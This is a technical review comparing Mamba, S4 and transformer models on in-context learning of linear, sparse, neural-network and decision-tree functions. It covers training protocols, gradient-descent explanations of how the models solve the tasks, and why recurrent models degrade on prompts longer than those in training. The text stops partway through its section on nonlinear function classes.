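# Mamba and Transformers on In-Context Regression and Function Learning

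## In-context regression, transformers and Mamba

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to infer a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. A language model does this when it reads "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and continues with "dog". In-context learning is hard to study in large language models because nobody knows exactly what their training text contained. Many studies therefore use a much smaller problem, in which the model reads pairs $(x, f(x))$ for some hidden function $f$, then one more input, the query, and has to output the value of $f$ there. For the simplest functions, researchers can compare the model's output with the best possible answer, which is known from statistics.

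Most early experiments used transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Gu and Dao (2023) proposed a rival architecture, Mamba, which is a state-space model (SSM). The layers of an SSM read a sequence one token at a time (here, each token is a vector) and update a fixed-size set of numbers, the hidden state, by a recurrence that is linear in that state. A transformer instead keeps a record of every token. This difference raises the question of whether a fixed-size state is enough to learn a function from examples and, if it is, what procedure the recurrence carries out.

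### The training protocol

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set out the protocol that the later comparisons with Mamba follow. A prompt is a sequence

$$x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}}$$

and each pair in it is an in-context example. The experimenter first picks a function class, the family from which the hidden functions come, such as all linear functions of 20 inputs. To make a prompt, the training program draws one function at random from the class, draws some inputs, computes the outputs and strings everything together. In the main experiment each input is a vector of 20 independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The function is $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where the weight vector $w$ is another 20 such draws.

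The design depends on the program drawing a new function for every prompt. With 64 prompts per step and 500,000 steps, the model was trained on about 32 million functions. Storing any particular $w$ in the model's weights would have been of little use, since that $w$ would not appear again. Training can usefully store only a method for predicting from the examples.

Training penalizes the model at every position and not only at the final query. If $\hat y_{i+1}$ is the model's prediction for $x_{i+1}$ after reading the first $i$ examples, the loss for one prompt is

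$$\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\bigl(\hat y_{i+1} - f(x_{i+1})\bigr)^2 .$$

The transformer cannot use later tokens when it makes a prediction, so one pass over a prompt of 41 pairs gives 41 predictions, the first from no examples and the last from 40. A single model therefore learns to predict from any number of examples up to 40, and testing it gives a curve of error against the number of examples.

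The model was a small GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters. Inputs and outputs occupied separate positions in the sequence. Each output was a single number, padded with zeros to the length of an input. A learned linear map then converted both inputs and outputs to 256-dimensional embeddings.

Garg and colleagues also used a curriculum, starting training with easier prompts. At first, only 5 of the 20 input coordinates were nonzero and each prompt held 11 pairs. The curriculum added one coordinate and two pairs every 2,000 steps, reaching 20 coordinates and 41 pairs after 30,000 steps, a small part of the run. It often made training about four times faster in 20 or more dimensions, and without it the loss in 50 dimensions did not change in 500,000 steps. It made little difference to the final model's performance on the 20-dimensional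 problem.

Papers in this area usually divide the error by the number of dimensions, so a model that always answers zero scores 1 on linear functions. On that scale, the 2022 transformers reached an error of 0.02 after 20 examples of a new linear function and 0.0006 after 40, close to the best possible. They also roughly matched or beat the standard algorithms for learning sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees.

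Garg and colleagues considered whether a model could do this by recalling a similar function from training. They calculated that the closest of 32 million stored weight vectors would still leave an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. The closest of those would leave an error of about 0.5, but the model did nearly as well as one trained on a new function every time, so it had learned some kind of procedure for regression.

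Out-of-distribution tests use prompts drawn differently from those in training to measure how general the learned procedure is. When all the example inputs shared one fixed pattern of signs, which the query almost never matched, the transformer's error after 40 examples was only 0.004. When the inputs were three times their usual size, the error rose to 0.58. Least squares makes no error in either case. Part of what the transformer had learned therefore depended on the scale of the numbers it had trained on.

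### Linear and sparse functions, and what to compare against

A linear function of 20 inputs has 20 unknown weights, and each noiseless example gives one equation in them. Least squares is the estimator that minimizes squared error on the in-context examples. Put the example inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y$, and the estimate is

$$\hat w = X^{+} y ,$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse that still works when there are too few equations. With 20 or more examples the equations pin down $w$ exactly and the error is zero. With fewer, many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, and the formula picks the shortest of them. This amounts to keeping the part of $w$ that lies in the directions the inputs have covered and setting the rest to zero. With Gaussian inputs the expected error after $k$ examples is then $1 - k/20$,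 a straight line from 1 down to 0. It is the best any method can do on this class, so the closeness of a model's curve to that line is the usual measure of success.

A sparse linear function has the same form, except that only 3 of the 20 weights are nonzero. The program draws $w$ as before and then wipes out all but three coordinates at random. Now least squares wastes information. There are only 1,140 ways to choose three coordinates out of 20, and a method that exploits this can find $w$ from far fewer than 20 examples. The standard one is the Lasso, which picks the $\hat w$ that minimizes

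$$\frac{1}{2k}\lVert y - X\hat w\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \hat w\rVert_1 .$$

The second term adds up the absolute values of the weights, and penalizing that sum pushes many of them to exactly zero. Garg and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ and kept the best, 0.01. After ten examples, the Lasso had an error of 0.08 and their transformer 0.09, while least squares would still have an error of 0.5. With only five examples to learn from, the Lasso had an error of 0.62 and the transformer 0.58.

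The Lasso estimate has no general formula. Ordinary software computes it iteratively, but the transformer reached about the same result in one pass through 12 layers. This is partly why people began to ask what algorithm such a model runs.

### Attention

A transformer layer mixes information between tokens by attention. From each token the layer computes three vectors with learned matrices: a key $k_j$, a value $v_j$ and a vector $q_j$ that it compares with the keys. (The usual name for $q_j$ is also "query", which is unfortunate, since it exists at every position and is not the query input at the end of a regression prompt.) In the notation of Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, with $D$ the length of a key, the output at position $t$ is

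$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j\le t} \exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D})\; v_j}{\sum_{j\le t} \exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D})} .$$

This is softmax attention, a weighted average of the values so far. The exponential makes the weighting sharp, so if one key matches $q_t$ much better than the others, its value gets nearly all the weight and the layer in effect looks up a single earlier token.

The drawback is that the layer must use every earlier key and value again at each new position. The exponential contains both $q_t$ and $k_j$, so the layer has to recompute the whole sum for each new query.

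Linear attention gets rid of the exponential. Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced it with a product of two separate functions, one of $q_t$ and one of $k_j$, and kept the denominator. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, used a barer form with no denominator, which is the easier one to follow:

$$o_t = \sum_{j\le t} v_j\,(k_j\cdot q_t) = \Bigl(\sum_{j\le t} v_j k_j^{\top}\Bigr) q_t = S_t\, q_t .$$

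Now $q_t$ comes out of the sum. What remains is a matrix $S_t$ whose size does not depend on how many tokens came before, and each new token simply adds to it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top} .$$

So linear attention is also a recurrence, and the layer can discard each token after adding it to $S_t$. But it picks out individual tokens less sharply than softmax attention does, because all the earlier tokens overlap in the sum $S_t$ and the layer has no exponential to single one out.

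### S4 and Mamba

State-space models arrive at a recurrence from a different direction. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced S4, the SSM from which Mamba descends. They began with a differential equation from control theory, $h'(t) = A h(t) + B u(t)$, in which an input signal $u$ drives a hidden state $h$. Chopping time into steps of size $\Delta$ turns it into

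$$h_t = \bar A h_{t-1} + \bar B u_t, \qquad o_t = C h_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is whatever token the layer reads at step $t$, which in a regression prompt may be an input, an output or both. (The papers on Mamba mostly write $x_t$ for it, and the clash with the regression inputs is a nuisance.) The bars mark the versions of $A$ and $B$ that already take the step size into account. Substituting the recurrence into itself gives

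$$o_t = \sum_{j\le t} C \bar A^{\,t-j} \bar B\, u_j ,$$

so the weight on an old token depends only on how long ago it came, never on what it was. This is convenient for training, because the sum is a convolution and a graphics card can compute the outputs at all positions at once. It is also the weakness of S4. The layer has no means of treating an important token differently from filler.

Mamba keeps the recurrence and makes its coefficients depend on the current token:

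$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t u_t, \qquad o_t = C_t h_t,$$

$$B_t = W_B u_t + b_B,\qquad C_t = W_C u_t + b_C,\qquad \Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(w_\Delta\cdot u_t + b_\Delta).$$

Softplus is the function $\log(1+e^z)$, which keeps the step size positive. The matrix $A$ is the same for every token, but it acts through $\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, so the old state's decay rate varies with the input. Gu and Dao named this input-dependent control *selection*. $B_t$ controls what the layer writes into the state, $\Delta_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, and $C_t$ controls what the layer reads out.

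The simplest case is the clearest. With a one-dimensional state, $A=-1$ and $B=1$, the equations reduce to

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,u_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from $u_t$. When $g_t$ is near 0 the token passes by and the state stays as it was. When $g_t$ is near 1 the token replaces the state. Mamba-2, a later version, has the same flavour: *From Markov to Laplace*, a 2025 analysis of how Mamba learns Markov chains in context, describes its state update (*From Markov to Laplace*, 2025) as one in which an input-dependent factor between 0 and 1 scales down the old state before the new token goes in.

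Gu and Dao tested how selection affects performance on a copying task in which the tokens to copy appear at random intervals among filler. A plain network of S4 layers got 18.3% right. The same network with selective layers got 97.0%, and the full Mamba design got 99.8%.

Mamba is closely related to linear attention. Park, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* that linear attention is a variant of a linear SSM. Mamba's $B_t$ corresponds to the key, $u_t$ to the value and $C_t$ to the query $q_t$, and the main thing Mamba adds is a decay on the state.

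### A growing store and a fixed-size state

Gu and Dao describe the choice between these architectures as a choice about compression. Attention does not compress the prompt at all, which makes it effective but computationally inefficient. A recurrent model has to fit everything it will need later into its state, which makes it efficient but limits its performance to what that state captures.

The transformer of Garg and colleagues stores 256 numbers for keys and 256 for values per token in each of its 12 layers. A regression prompt with 40 examples and a query has 81 tokens, so the model stores about half a million numbers by the end, and would store more for a longer prompt. A Mamba layer's state is the same size after 40 examples as after one.

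A fixed-size state need not be a handicap for linear functions. Least squares depends on the examples only through two sums, $\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$ and $\sum_i y_i x_i$. In 20 dimensions these contain 210 and 20 distinct numbers, so a state of 230 numbers holds everything exact least squares requires, and a recurrence can keep it up to date however long the prompt is. A task such as returning the value paired with a particular key is different, because every pair matters separately. The hard part for either architecture is computing $\hat w$ from the two sums, which takes a matrix inversion, and neither attention nor a linear recurrence has an operation for that.

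### One gradient step

Much of the theory therefore starts from something cruder that needs only the second sum. Take the squared error on $N$ examples,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 ,$$

whose gradient is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. Gradient descent moves $w$ a little way against the gradient. Start at $w=0$, where the gradient is just $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and take one step with learning rate 1. The result is

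$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i .$$

Linear attention can compute this directly. The prediction for a query $x_q$ is $w\cdot x_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$, which is the linear attention formula with keys $x_i$, values $y_i$ and query $x_q$. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, one linear attention layer is equal to one gradient step. They also trained such a layer on 10-dimensional regression, and its loss matched that of a gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate.

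A recurrent layer can get the same vector from a running sum, $s_i = s_{i-1} + y_i x_i$, with a division by $N$ at the end. To do this it must multiply $y_i$ by $x_i$, which a Mamba layer can do through selection. It runs its recurrence separately for each coordinate of the token but computes $B_t$ from the whole token. If the token contains both $x_i$ and $y_i$, then in the coordinate that carries $y_i$ the layer can write $y_i B_i$ into the state, where $B_i$ contains $x_i$. An S4 layer adds up tokens with fixed coefficients, so it cannot form the product. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, conclude from this that S4 cannot truly learn in context. This holds for the single layer they analyse but seems too strong for a full S4 network, which has nonlinear operations between its layers.

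Both constructions assume that $x_i$ and $y_i$ arrive in one token. Garg and colleagues' protocol puts them in consecutive tokens, so an earlier part of the network has to combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that trained transformers do this.

An example with two dimensions shows how far one step gets. Let the true weights be $(2,-1)$ and the example inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The outputs are 2 and $2-1=1$. The running sum is $2\cdot(1,0) = (2,0)$ after the first pair and $(2,0)+1\cdot(1,1)=(3,1)$ after the second, and dividing by two gives

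$$w = (1.5,\ 0.5).$$

Least squares solves $w_1 = 2$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, which gives exactly $(2,-1)$. For the query $(0,1)$ the right answer is $-1$, but the gradient step predicts $0.5$, which has the wrong sign. Attention makes the same prediction, because the query's inner products with the two inputs are 0 and 1, which gives $\frac12(2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 1) = 0.5$.

The one-step estimate is inaccurate because the two inputs overlap. Since $y_i = w\cdot x_i$, the estimate equals the true $w$ multiplied by the matrix $\frac1N\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$. With Gaussian inputs, that matrix approaches the identity as the number of examples grows, so the estimate converges to $w$, but slowly. In 20 dimensions with 40 examples, the expected error of one step is $21/40$, or about 0.53, and the best learning rate only reduces it to $21/61$, or about 0.34. The trained transformer's error was 0.0006. Garg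 and colleagues ran this estimator as a baseline called averaging, and it did far worse than their model.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no choice of weights lets a single layer of linear attention do better than one gradient step. A model that does better must have more layers, softmax, or some other operation. More gradient steps would help. In the example, a second step moves the estimate to $(1.25,\ 0)$, which is nearer to $(2,-1)$, and further steps converge on that point.

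### The two disputes

The first comparisons of Mamba with transformers on these tasks appeared in 2024, and researchers disagree about how well Mamba does. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, found that it closely matches transformers on simple functions. Park and colleagues agree about standard regression but found that which architecture does better depends on the function class. Some are more pessimistic, arguing that a fixed-size state must fail when the task is to return specific items from the prompt, and that the remedy is to add some attention back.

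The other dispute is about which algorithm Mamba uses. Grazzi and colleagues interpret their measurements as a sign that Mamba refines its prediction layer by layer, like an iterative optimizer. Jiang and colleagues argue that a trained Mamba layer updates an estimate of $w$ with each example it reads, using a variant of online gradient descent. A third view is that the model approximates the Bayes predictor, which has the lowest expected error for the task distribution, because training on squared error rewards this. More than one of these views could be right, since the Bayesian view describes the model's predictions and the other two describe how it computes them.

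## The view that Mamba matches transformers: linear and sparse linear regression

Two groups compared Mamba with transformers on in-context regression in February 2024, both using the protocol of Garg and colleagues. Grazzi and colleagues studied one model size closely, while Park and colleagues trained models of many sizes and compared them at equal compute. Both groups report that Mamba matches transformers on linear functions, a result that holds for prompts no longer than those in training.

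### The two designs

The transformer of Grazzi and colleagues was the 12-layer, 9.5-million-parameter model of the 2022 experiments with one part removed. Transformers normally receive a positional encoding, a vector that marks each token's place in the prompt. Grazzi and colleagues left it out because they had seen it hurt the model on prompts longer than those in training. They also argued that in-context examples form a set, so their order should not matter. (The order of tokens still matters, since the model has to know which output goes with which input. But each token attends only to the tokens before it, and this alone gives a transformer some information about position.)

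Their Mamba had the same width as the transformer, 256, but twice as many layers, 24. A transformer layer consists of attention followed by a small feed-forward network. A Mamba layer merges the two into one block with about half as many parameters, so doubling the layers gives the two models about the same total. S4 also had 24 layers, and they widened it to 435 to reach about 10 million parameters. For their main experiments they lowered the learning rate gradually on a cosine schedule, because this consistently gave better results than the constant rate used in 2022. They trained three models of each kind from different random starts.

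Memory is unlikely to limit Mamba on this problem. With Mamba's usual settings, each block doubles the width internally to 512 channels and stores 16 numbers per channel, or 8,192 numbers per block. Exact least squares in 20 dimensions needs only 230.

Park and colleagues trained each architecture in four sizes. The smallest models had 420,000 to 460,000 parameters and the largest had 86 to 90 million. At every size except the largest, they also varied the shape, for example 8 layers of width 512 against 32 layers of width 256. They counted two Mamba blocks as one layer, which is equivalent to the doubling in the other study. They trained every regression model for 500,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, using batches of 64 prompts. The learning rate stayed constant within each run, but they tried several values. For each architecture, they plotted the best model at each amount of training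 computation, including models from 100,000 and 300,000 steps.

Their unit of computation is the multiplication. For a prompt of $L$ tokens and a model of width $D$, their counts come to

$$12LD^2 + 2L^2D \quad\text{for a transformer layer,}\qquad 12LD^2 + 464LD \quad\text{for a Mamba layer.}$$

The first term is the same in both. The second is mostly the compute used to mix information between tokens, and it grows with the square of the prompt length only in the transformer. The two layers use equal compute at $L=232$ tokens, or 116 pairs. The linear regression prompts held 41 pairs and the sparse ones 101, which was too short for Mamba's scaling to save compute. A Mamba layer used slightly more compute than a transformer layer of the same width on both tasks.

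### Results on linear and sparse functions

Park and colleagues found that Mamba matched the transformer on ordinary linear regression, and that it continued to do so as they increased training compute. Among the smaller models, Mamba tended to do somewhat better than a transformer of the same depth. Grazzi and colleagues also report a close match on this task, but their evidence is more limited. They trained only one model of each kind on ordinary Gaussian inputs, using the old constant learning rate. Their three-run comparison used skewed inputs, and both architectures learned the task there too.

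The sparse class reveals more about what a model has learned, because a model that had learned only least squares would do much worse than one that exploits the sparsity. Park and colleagues rate Mamba and the transformer as equal on this class too. Garg and colleagues' transformer had come close to the Lasso, so Mamba very probably exploits the sparsity as well.

Park and colleagues describe their score as the squared error averaged over all positions in the prompt, and then over 1,280 test prompts. In linear regression, two architectures can be on par by this score and still differ a good deal in how accurately they predict once they have enough examples for an exact solution. Predictions from fewer than 20 examples dominate the average, so even least squares has an average error of about 0.24 over a prompt of 41 pairs. If two models match least squares on those early predictions, but one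 then has an error of 0.0006 and the other 0.01, the second model's later error is about 17 times larger, while its average is only 2% higher.

*Can Mamba In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?*, a 2024 workshop paper, reported that Mamba also matched transformers on prompts that mix several tasks, and that it converged faster in training.

### Why S4 fails where Mamba succeeds

Grazzi and colleagues found that S4 could not solve the regression task even on prompts like those it was trained on, although it had as many parameters as the other two models. They suspected the cause was S4's fixed recurrence, which Gu and Dao had also blamed for its failure to copy selected tokens.

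To separate the effect of the recurrence from that of the rest of the architecture, Park and colleagues replaced Mamba's input-dependent recurrence (selection) with S4's fixed one and left everything else unchanged. On linear regression, the resulting model, S4-Mamba, performed much closer to Mamba than to S4. This suggests that selection is not the main reason for Mamba's success, since S4-Mamba would otherwise have done about as badly as S4.

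The other parts of a Mamba block may explain why. The block splits its input into two branches. One passes through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few tokens just before it, and then through the recurrence. The other skips both. The block then multiplies the two branches coordinate by coordinate, an operation called the gate.

With a gate, a network can multiply inputs by outputs even if its recurrence is fixed. Suppose the first block has reached the token that holds $y_i$. Its convolution can fetch $x_i$ from the token before, and its gate can multiply that by $y_i$, so the block outputs $y_i x_i$. In the next block, a fixed recurrence without decay adds these vectors up to $s = \sum_i y_i x_i$. When the query $x_q$ arrives, the gate multiplies $s$ by $x_q$ coordinate by coordinate, and the block's output layer sums the products to give

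$$s\cdot x_q = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

Apart from the factor $1/N$, this is the prediction of one gradient step, computed without selection. The sketch omits the nonlinear functions inside the block and how the network distinguishes input tokens from output tokens. A trained network has many more blocks that could handle both.

The argument that S4 cannot multiply $x_i$ by $y_i$ does not extend to a fixed recurrence inside a gated block. Park and colleagues conclude that, for linear regression, gating and how the blocks are stacked matter more than selection. They changed the gating and the order of the modules at the same time, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. The conclusion is also specific to linear functions, since selection made a meaningful difference when the functions to be learned were neural networks and decision trees.

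### How much depends on the training recipe

Park and colleagues repeated the linear regression experiment with a common recipe for training language models. They switched the optimizer to AdamW and used a learning rate that rose for the first 50,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. This improved the larger models most and helped Mamba considerably more than the transformer. One likely reason is that large, deep Mamba models are prone to gradient explosions, in which a single huge update ruins the model. Park and colleagues had to cap gradient size to keep training stable.

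They kept plain Adam for their main experiments, for consistency with earlier work on transformers, and their general conclusions held with either recipe. But the two architectures are so close on linear regression that the choice of optimizer can decide which performs better, so their main plots probably understate Mamba's performance a little. Grazzi and colleagues used a cosine schedule for both architectures in their main comparison, which removes part of the problem.

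In the same experiments, they varied depth from 2 to 128 layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and measured the error after 40 examples. Two-layer transformers did poorly on linear regression however wide they were, and two-layer Mamba models did too, though less so. Models with 128 layers did badly if they were too narrow. The best results came from models with 4 to 32 layers, and the models of Grazzi and colleagues are well inside that range. We would expect poor results at two layers if each layer did only a small part of the computation, but these results don't show which algorithm the models use.

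### Training on skewed inputs

In the main experiment of Grazzi and colleagues, the training program picks 20 random perpendicular directions for each prompt and draws the inputs from a Gaussian whose variance is large in some of these directions and very small in others. It still draws the weight vector $w$ from an ordinary Gaussian. Least squares therefore remains the best possible predictor, since without noise its optimality depends on the distribution of $w$, not that of the inputs.

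The paper describes the skew inconsistently. According to the main text, the variance in the $i$-th direction is proportional to $1/i^2$. According to the appendix, the program multiplies a standard Gaussian vector by a matrix with eigenvalues $1, 1/4, \ldots, 1/400$, which would make the variance proportional to $1/i^4$, since variance scales with the square of the multiplier.

The two versions are quite different problems. With $1/i^2$, the leading direction accounts for 63% of the variance in the outputs and the last ten directions together for about 3%. With $1/i^4$, the leading direction accounts for 92% and the last ten for about 0.02%. In the second case, a model could ignore the half of the weights that lie along the last ten directions and still have a very small error on prompts like those in training. Good performance on the skewed task would be weaker evidence that the model solves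 the whole regression problem, and the tests with other kinds of input would matter more.

Grazzi and colleagues chose skewed training inputs because both architectures then did better on out-of-distribution tests. The one-step gradient estimate helps explain why. With many examples it converges to $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and this equals $w$ for every $w$ only if $\Sigma$ is the identity. A model trained only on standard Gaussian inputs can therefore fit its training data with a method that assumes identity covariance. If every training prompt has its own skew, no fixed correction works, and the model has to account for the spread of the inputs in each prompt.

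For the out-of-distribution tests, they returned to standard Gaussian inputs and either added noise to the outputs, set half of the input coordinates to zero, or applied the shared sign pattern that Garg and colleagues had used. Mamba and transformer models trained on skewed inputs were robust to these changes, but S4 was not. Mamba and transformer models trained on standard Gaussian inputs were less robust.

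Some of these tests are closer to the skewed training data than they look. When all the example inputs share a sign pattern $s$ (a vector of $+1$s and $-1$s), the average of $x x^\top$ is

$$\Bigl(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Bigr) I + \frac{2}{\pi}\, s s^{\top}.$$

In 20 dimensions this matrix has one eigenvalue of about 13.1, in the direction of $s$, and nineteen of about 0.36. The inputs are therefore heavily skewed along one random direction, much like the training inputs. Setting ten coordinates to zero is an extreme case of such skew, with ten eigenvalues of zero. The models are robust in both tests, but the tests measure how well a model handles unusual input geometry, and training on skewed inputs gives it practice with such geometry.

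The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The models trained on standard inputs used a different learning-rate schedule from the others, which may explain some of the difference, and there was only one run of each.

### Prompts longer than those in training

The two architectures perform differently when a prompt has more examples than any in training. Grazzi and colleagues trained on linear functions with about 40 examples per prompt and tested with up to 500. On linear tasks, all three of their Mamba models got worse beyond the training length, while two of the three transformers barely did. Least squares makes no error at any of these lengths, so the extra examples should not have made any model worse.

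This is the main evidence against the claim that the two are equivalent on linear functions, and it matters more because long inputs are the reason for wanting a recurrent model. However, Grazzi and colleagues compared Mamba with a transformer whose positional encoding they had removed to help it with longer prompts, and a standard transformer would have done worse.

The results were better on other tasks. Both architectures kept improving past 40 examples on noisy linear regression, small neural networks and decision trees.

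A difference in the tasks may account for this. Noiseless linear regression is finished after 20 examples. Nothing remains to gain from a longer prompt, so any disturbance inside the model shows up as a rise in the error. With noise, more examples do help. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, least squares in $d$ dimensions has an expected error (beyond the noise in the query's own output) of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{N-d-1}$$

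after $N$ examples. For $d=20$ and $\sigma^2=1$ this is 1.05 after 40 examples and 0.25 after 100. A gain of that size can outweigh a moderate disturbance, and the same may happen with neural networks and trees, where the error at the training length is still far from zero. On this reading Mamba's internal computation drifts on all long prompts, but the drift only becomes visible when the task leaves nothing more to learn.

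In the noisy setting, Mamba improved after the 40th example, which a model that relied on only the most recent 40 examples could not do. Mamba's state therefore also retains information from examples before the most recent 40.

Grazzi and colleagues then repeated the skewed experiment with more examples in the training prompts, again with three runs for each setting. With longer training prompts, both Mamba and the transformers predicted well over a wider range of lengths. The transformers generally degraded much less outside that range.

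### Why recurrent models fail beyond their training length

Language models with a recurrent state have a similar weakness, and researchers have looked into its cause. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied Mamba, Mamba-2 and two other recurrent architectures on ordinary text. (Gu also helped design S4 and Mamba.) The published Mamba models had trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, and their predictions became much worse some way beyond that length.

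Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose the *unexplored states hypothesis* as an explanation. A recurrent model's output depends on the current token and the hidden state. In training, the state always starts at zero and evolves for a limited number of steps, so the model only learns to use the states that arise in that time. If the state keeps changing after that, the model has to use kinds of states that did not arise in training. In one Mamba-2 model, the spread of the numbers in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048.

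Several of their results fit this account. Models trained on longer passages coped with longer text, and larger models needed longer training passages than smaller ones did. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 coped with long text early in training but no longer did once it had trained on more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually considered optimal for its size. It appears to have fitted more and more closely to the states that occur in short passages. The regression models also trained for a long time. Their 32 million prompts of 81 tokens amount to about 270 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the usual rule for text. This comparison is loose because a vector in a regression prompt is not equivalent to a token of text.

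Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measured how much the earliest tokens influence a prediction. They took the difference between the model's prediction from the whole text and its prediction from only the most recent part. This difference should be small, because text from thousands of tokens ago should rarely affect the next word much. It was large in the models that failed on long text, which had become too sensitive to the beginning of the sequence.

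The most direct evidence comes from attempts to fix the problem. If unfamiliar states are the cause, training a model from nonzero starting states should help. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu took finished Mamba-2 models of three sizes, trained them for 100 more steps (about 0.02% of the original training), and compared four ways of choosing the starting state.

| Starting state in the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
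|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of fixed size | slight improvement | no repair | no repair |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | large improvement | large improvement | no repair |
| Final state from a different text ("state passing") | repaired up to 32,000 tokens | repaired up to 32,000 tokens | repaired up to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state from the previous chunk of the same text | repaired up to 32,000 tokens | repaired up to 32,000 tokens | repaired up to 32,000 tokens |

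The repair worked better when the starting states were closer to real ones, as the hypothesis predicts. With 500 extra steps, the models could handle 128,000 tokens. State passing did this without any long texts. It also left the models with larger states than before at almost every position, so large numbers in the state are not harmful in themselves. The distribution of the repaired models' states stayed roughly constant past the training length.

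The repairs also helped on tasks that need information from far back. A small Mamba-2 trained to copy strings of 50 to 100 characters got 27% of the characters right on strings of 300, and 47% when trained with state passing. A 780-million-parameter model trained with the fitted noise always found a five-digit number hidden in a text of 256,000 tokens.

### Whether the explanation carries over to regression

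Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did not test regression, but the hypothesis fits the results of Grazzi and colleagues rather well. It predicts that longer training prompts widen the range of lengths a model can handle, and they did. Regression also gives the state an obvious way to leave the range it had in training. If a layer keeps a running sum such as $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum after 80 examples is about twice as large as any that later layers received in training, and after 400 examples about ten times as large.

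A running average would avoid this, but Mamba has no easy way to compute one. In the simplest Mamba recurrence, where each token replaces a fraction $g_t$ of the state, the state is the average of everything so far only if $g_t = 1/t$. Mamba computes $g_t$ from the current token, which does not contain $t$, so an earlier layer would have to supply a count. On a long prompt, that count would exceed any seen in training. A constant $g$ keeps the state within bounds, but old examples fade, and the layer effectively retains only about the last $1/g$ of them.

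Softmax attention does not have this difficulty because it divides by the sum of its weights, so its output is a weighted average at any prompt length. This may be why two of the three transformers barely degraded, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the third did degrade. The first thing to check would be how the hidden states of the Mamba models change on long prompts, which Grazzi and colleagues did not measure.

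Yingfa Chen and colleagues explain the failure on long text differently. According to Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, Chen's group argued in 2024 that the state has more capacity than short training passages require, so the model never learns to forget. If that is right, one remedy is to make it forget. This would be good enough for noiseless linear regression, where any 20 recent examples determine $w$ exactly, but in noisy regression it would throw away useful evidence.

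State passing, the repair that works best on text without long passages, has a similar drawback here. The model starts from the final state of another prompt, which contains information about another function. It has to learn to discount that state, whereas the early examples in a long regression prompt are as informative as the late ones. Starting from the final state of the previous chunk of the same prompt looks more suitable. A prompt of 400 examples of one function could be split into ten chunks of 40, and the state passed between chunks would hold correct evidence about that function. If a Mamba trained this way stayed accurate at 400 examples, the failure on long prompts would be due to the training, not the architecture.

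## The view that each architecture suits different functions: neural networks, decision trees and parity

On linear functions, Mamba and transformers differ mainly on prompts longer than those in training, but on some other function classes they differ at ordinary lengths too. Transformers seem to learn decision trees better than Mamba does. Mamba easily learned sparse parity, a simple discrete function, but Park and colleagues could not get a transformer to learn it in a million training steps. They conclude that neither architecture is good at every task. A later study got transformers to learn parity by mixing other tasks into their training, so the earlier failure now looks less like a limit of the transformer.

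### Neural networks and decision trees

Both 2024 studies took these two classes from Garg and colleagues. The neural-network functions have the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{100} a_i \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x),$$

where $x$ holds 20 standard normal draws and the weights $a_i$ and $w_i$ are random too. The function $\max(0,z)$, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each such network has 2,100 weights and the training prompts held about 100 examples, so the examples cannot determine the weights and a model has to settle for an approximation.

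A decision tree of depth 4 puts an input through four tests in a row. Each test looks at one of the input's 20 coordinates and sends the input right if that coordinate is positive and left otherwise. The tree has 15 tests, each on a randomly chosen coordinate, and 16 leaves, each with a random value from the standard normal distribution. The output is the value at the leaf the input reaches, so it depends only on the signs of the coordinates and can jump when a single coordinate changes sign.

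The two classes differ in how nonlinear they are, and the neural networks are mostly linear. For a standard normal $z$, the mean square of $\max(0,z)$ is $1/2$. The function's mean contributes $1/(2\pi)\approx 0.16$ of this and its linear part another $0.25$. The output weights have random signs, so on average the same proportions hold for the whole network, and a linear rule plus a constant captures about 82% of its mean square. Such a rule, fitted by least squares to 100 examples, would have an error of roughly 0.23, where always answering zero has an error of 1.

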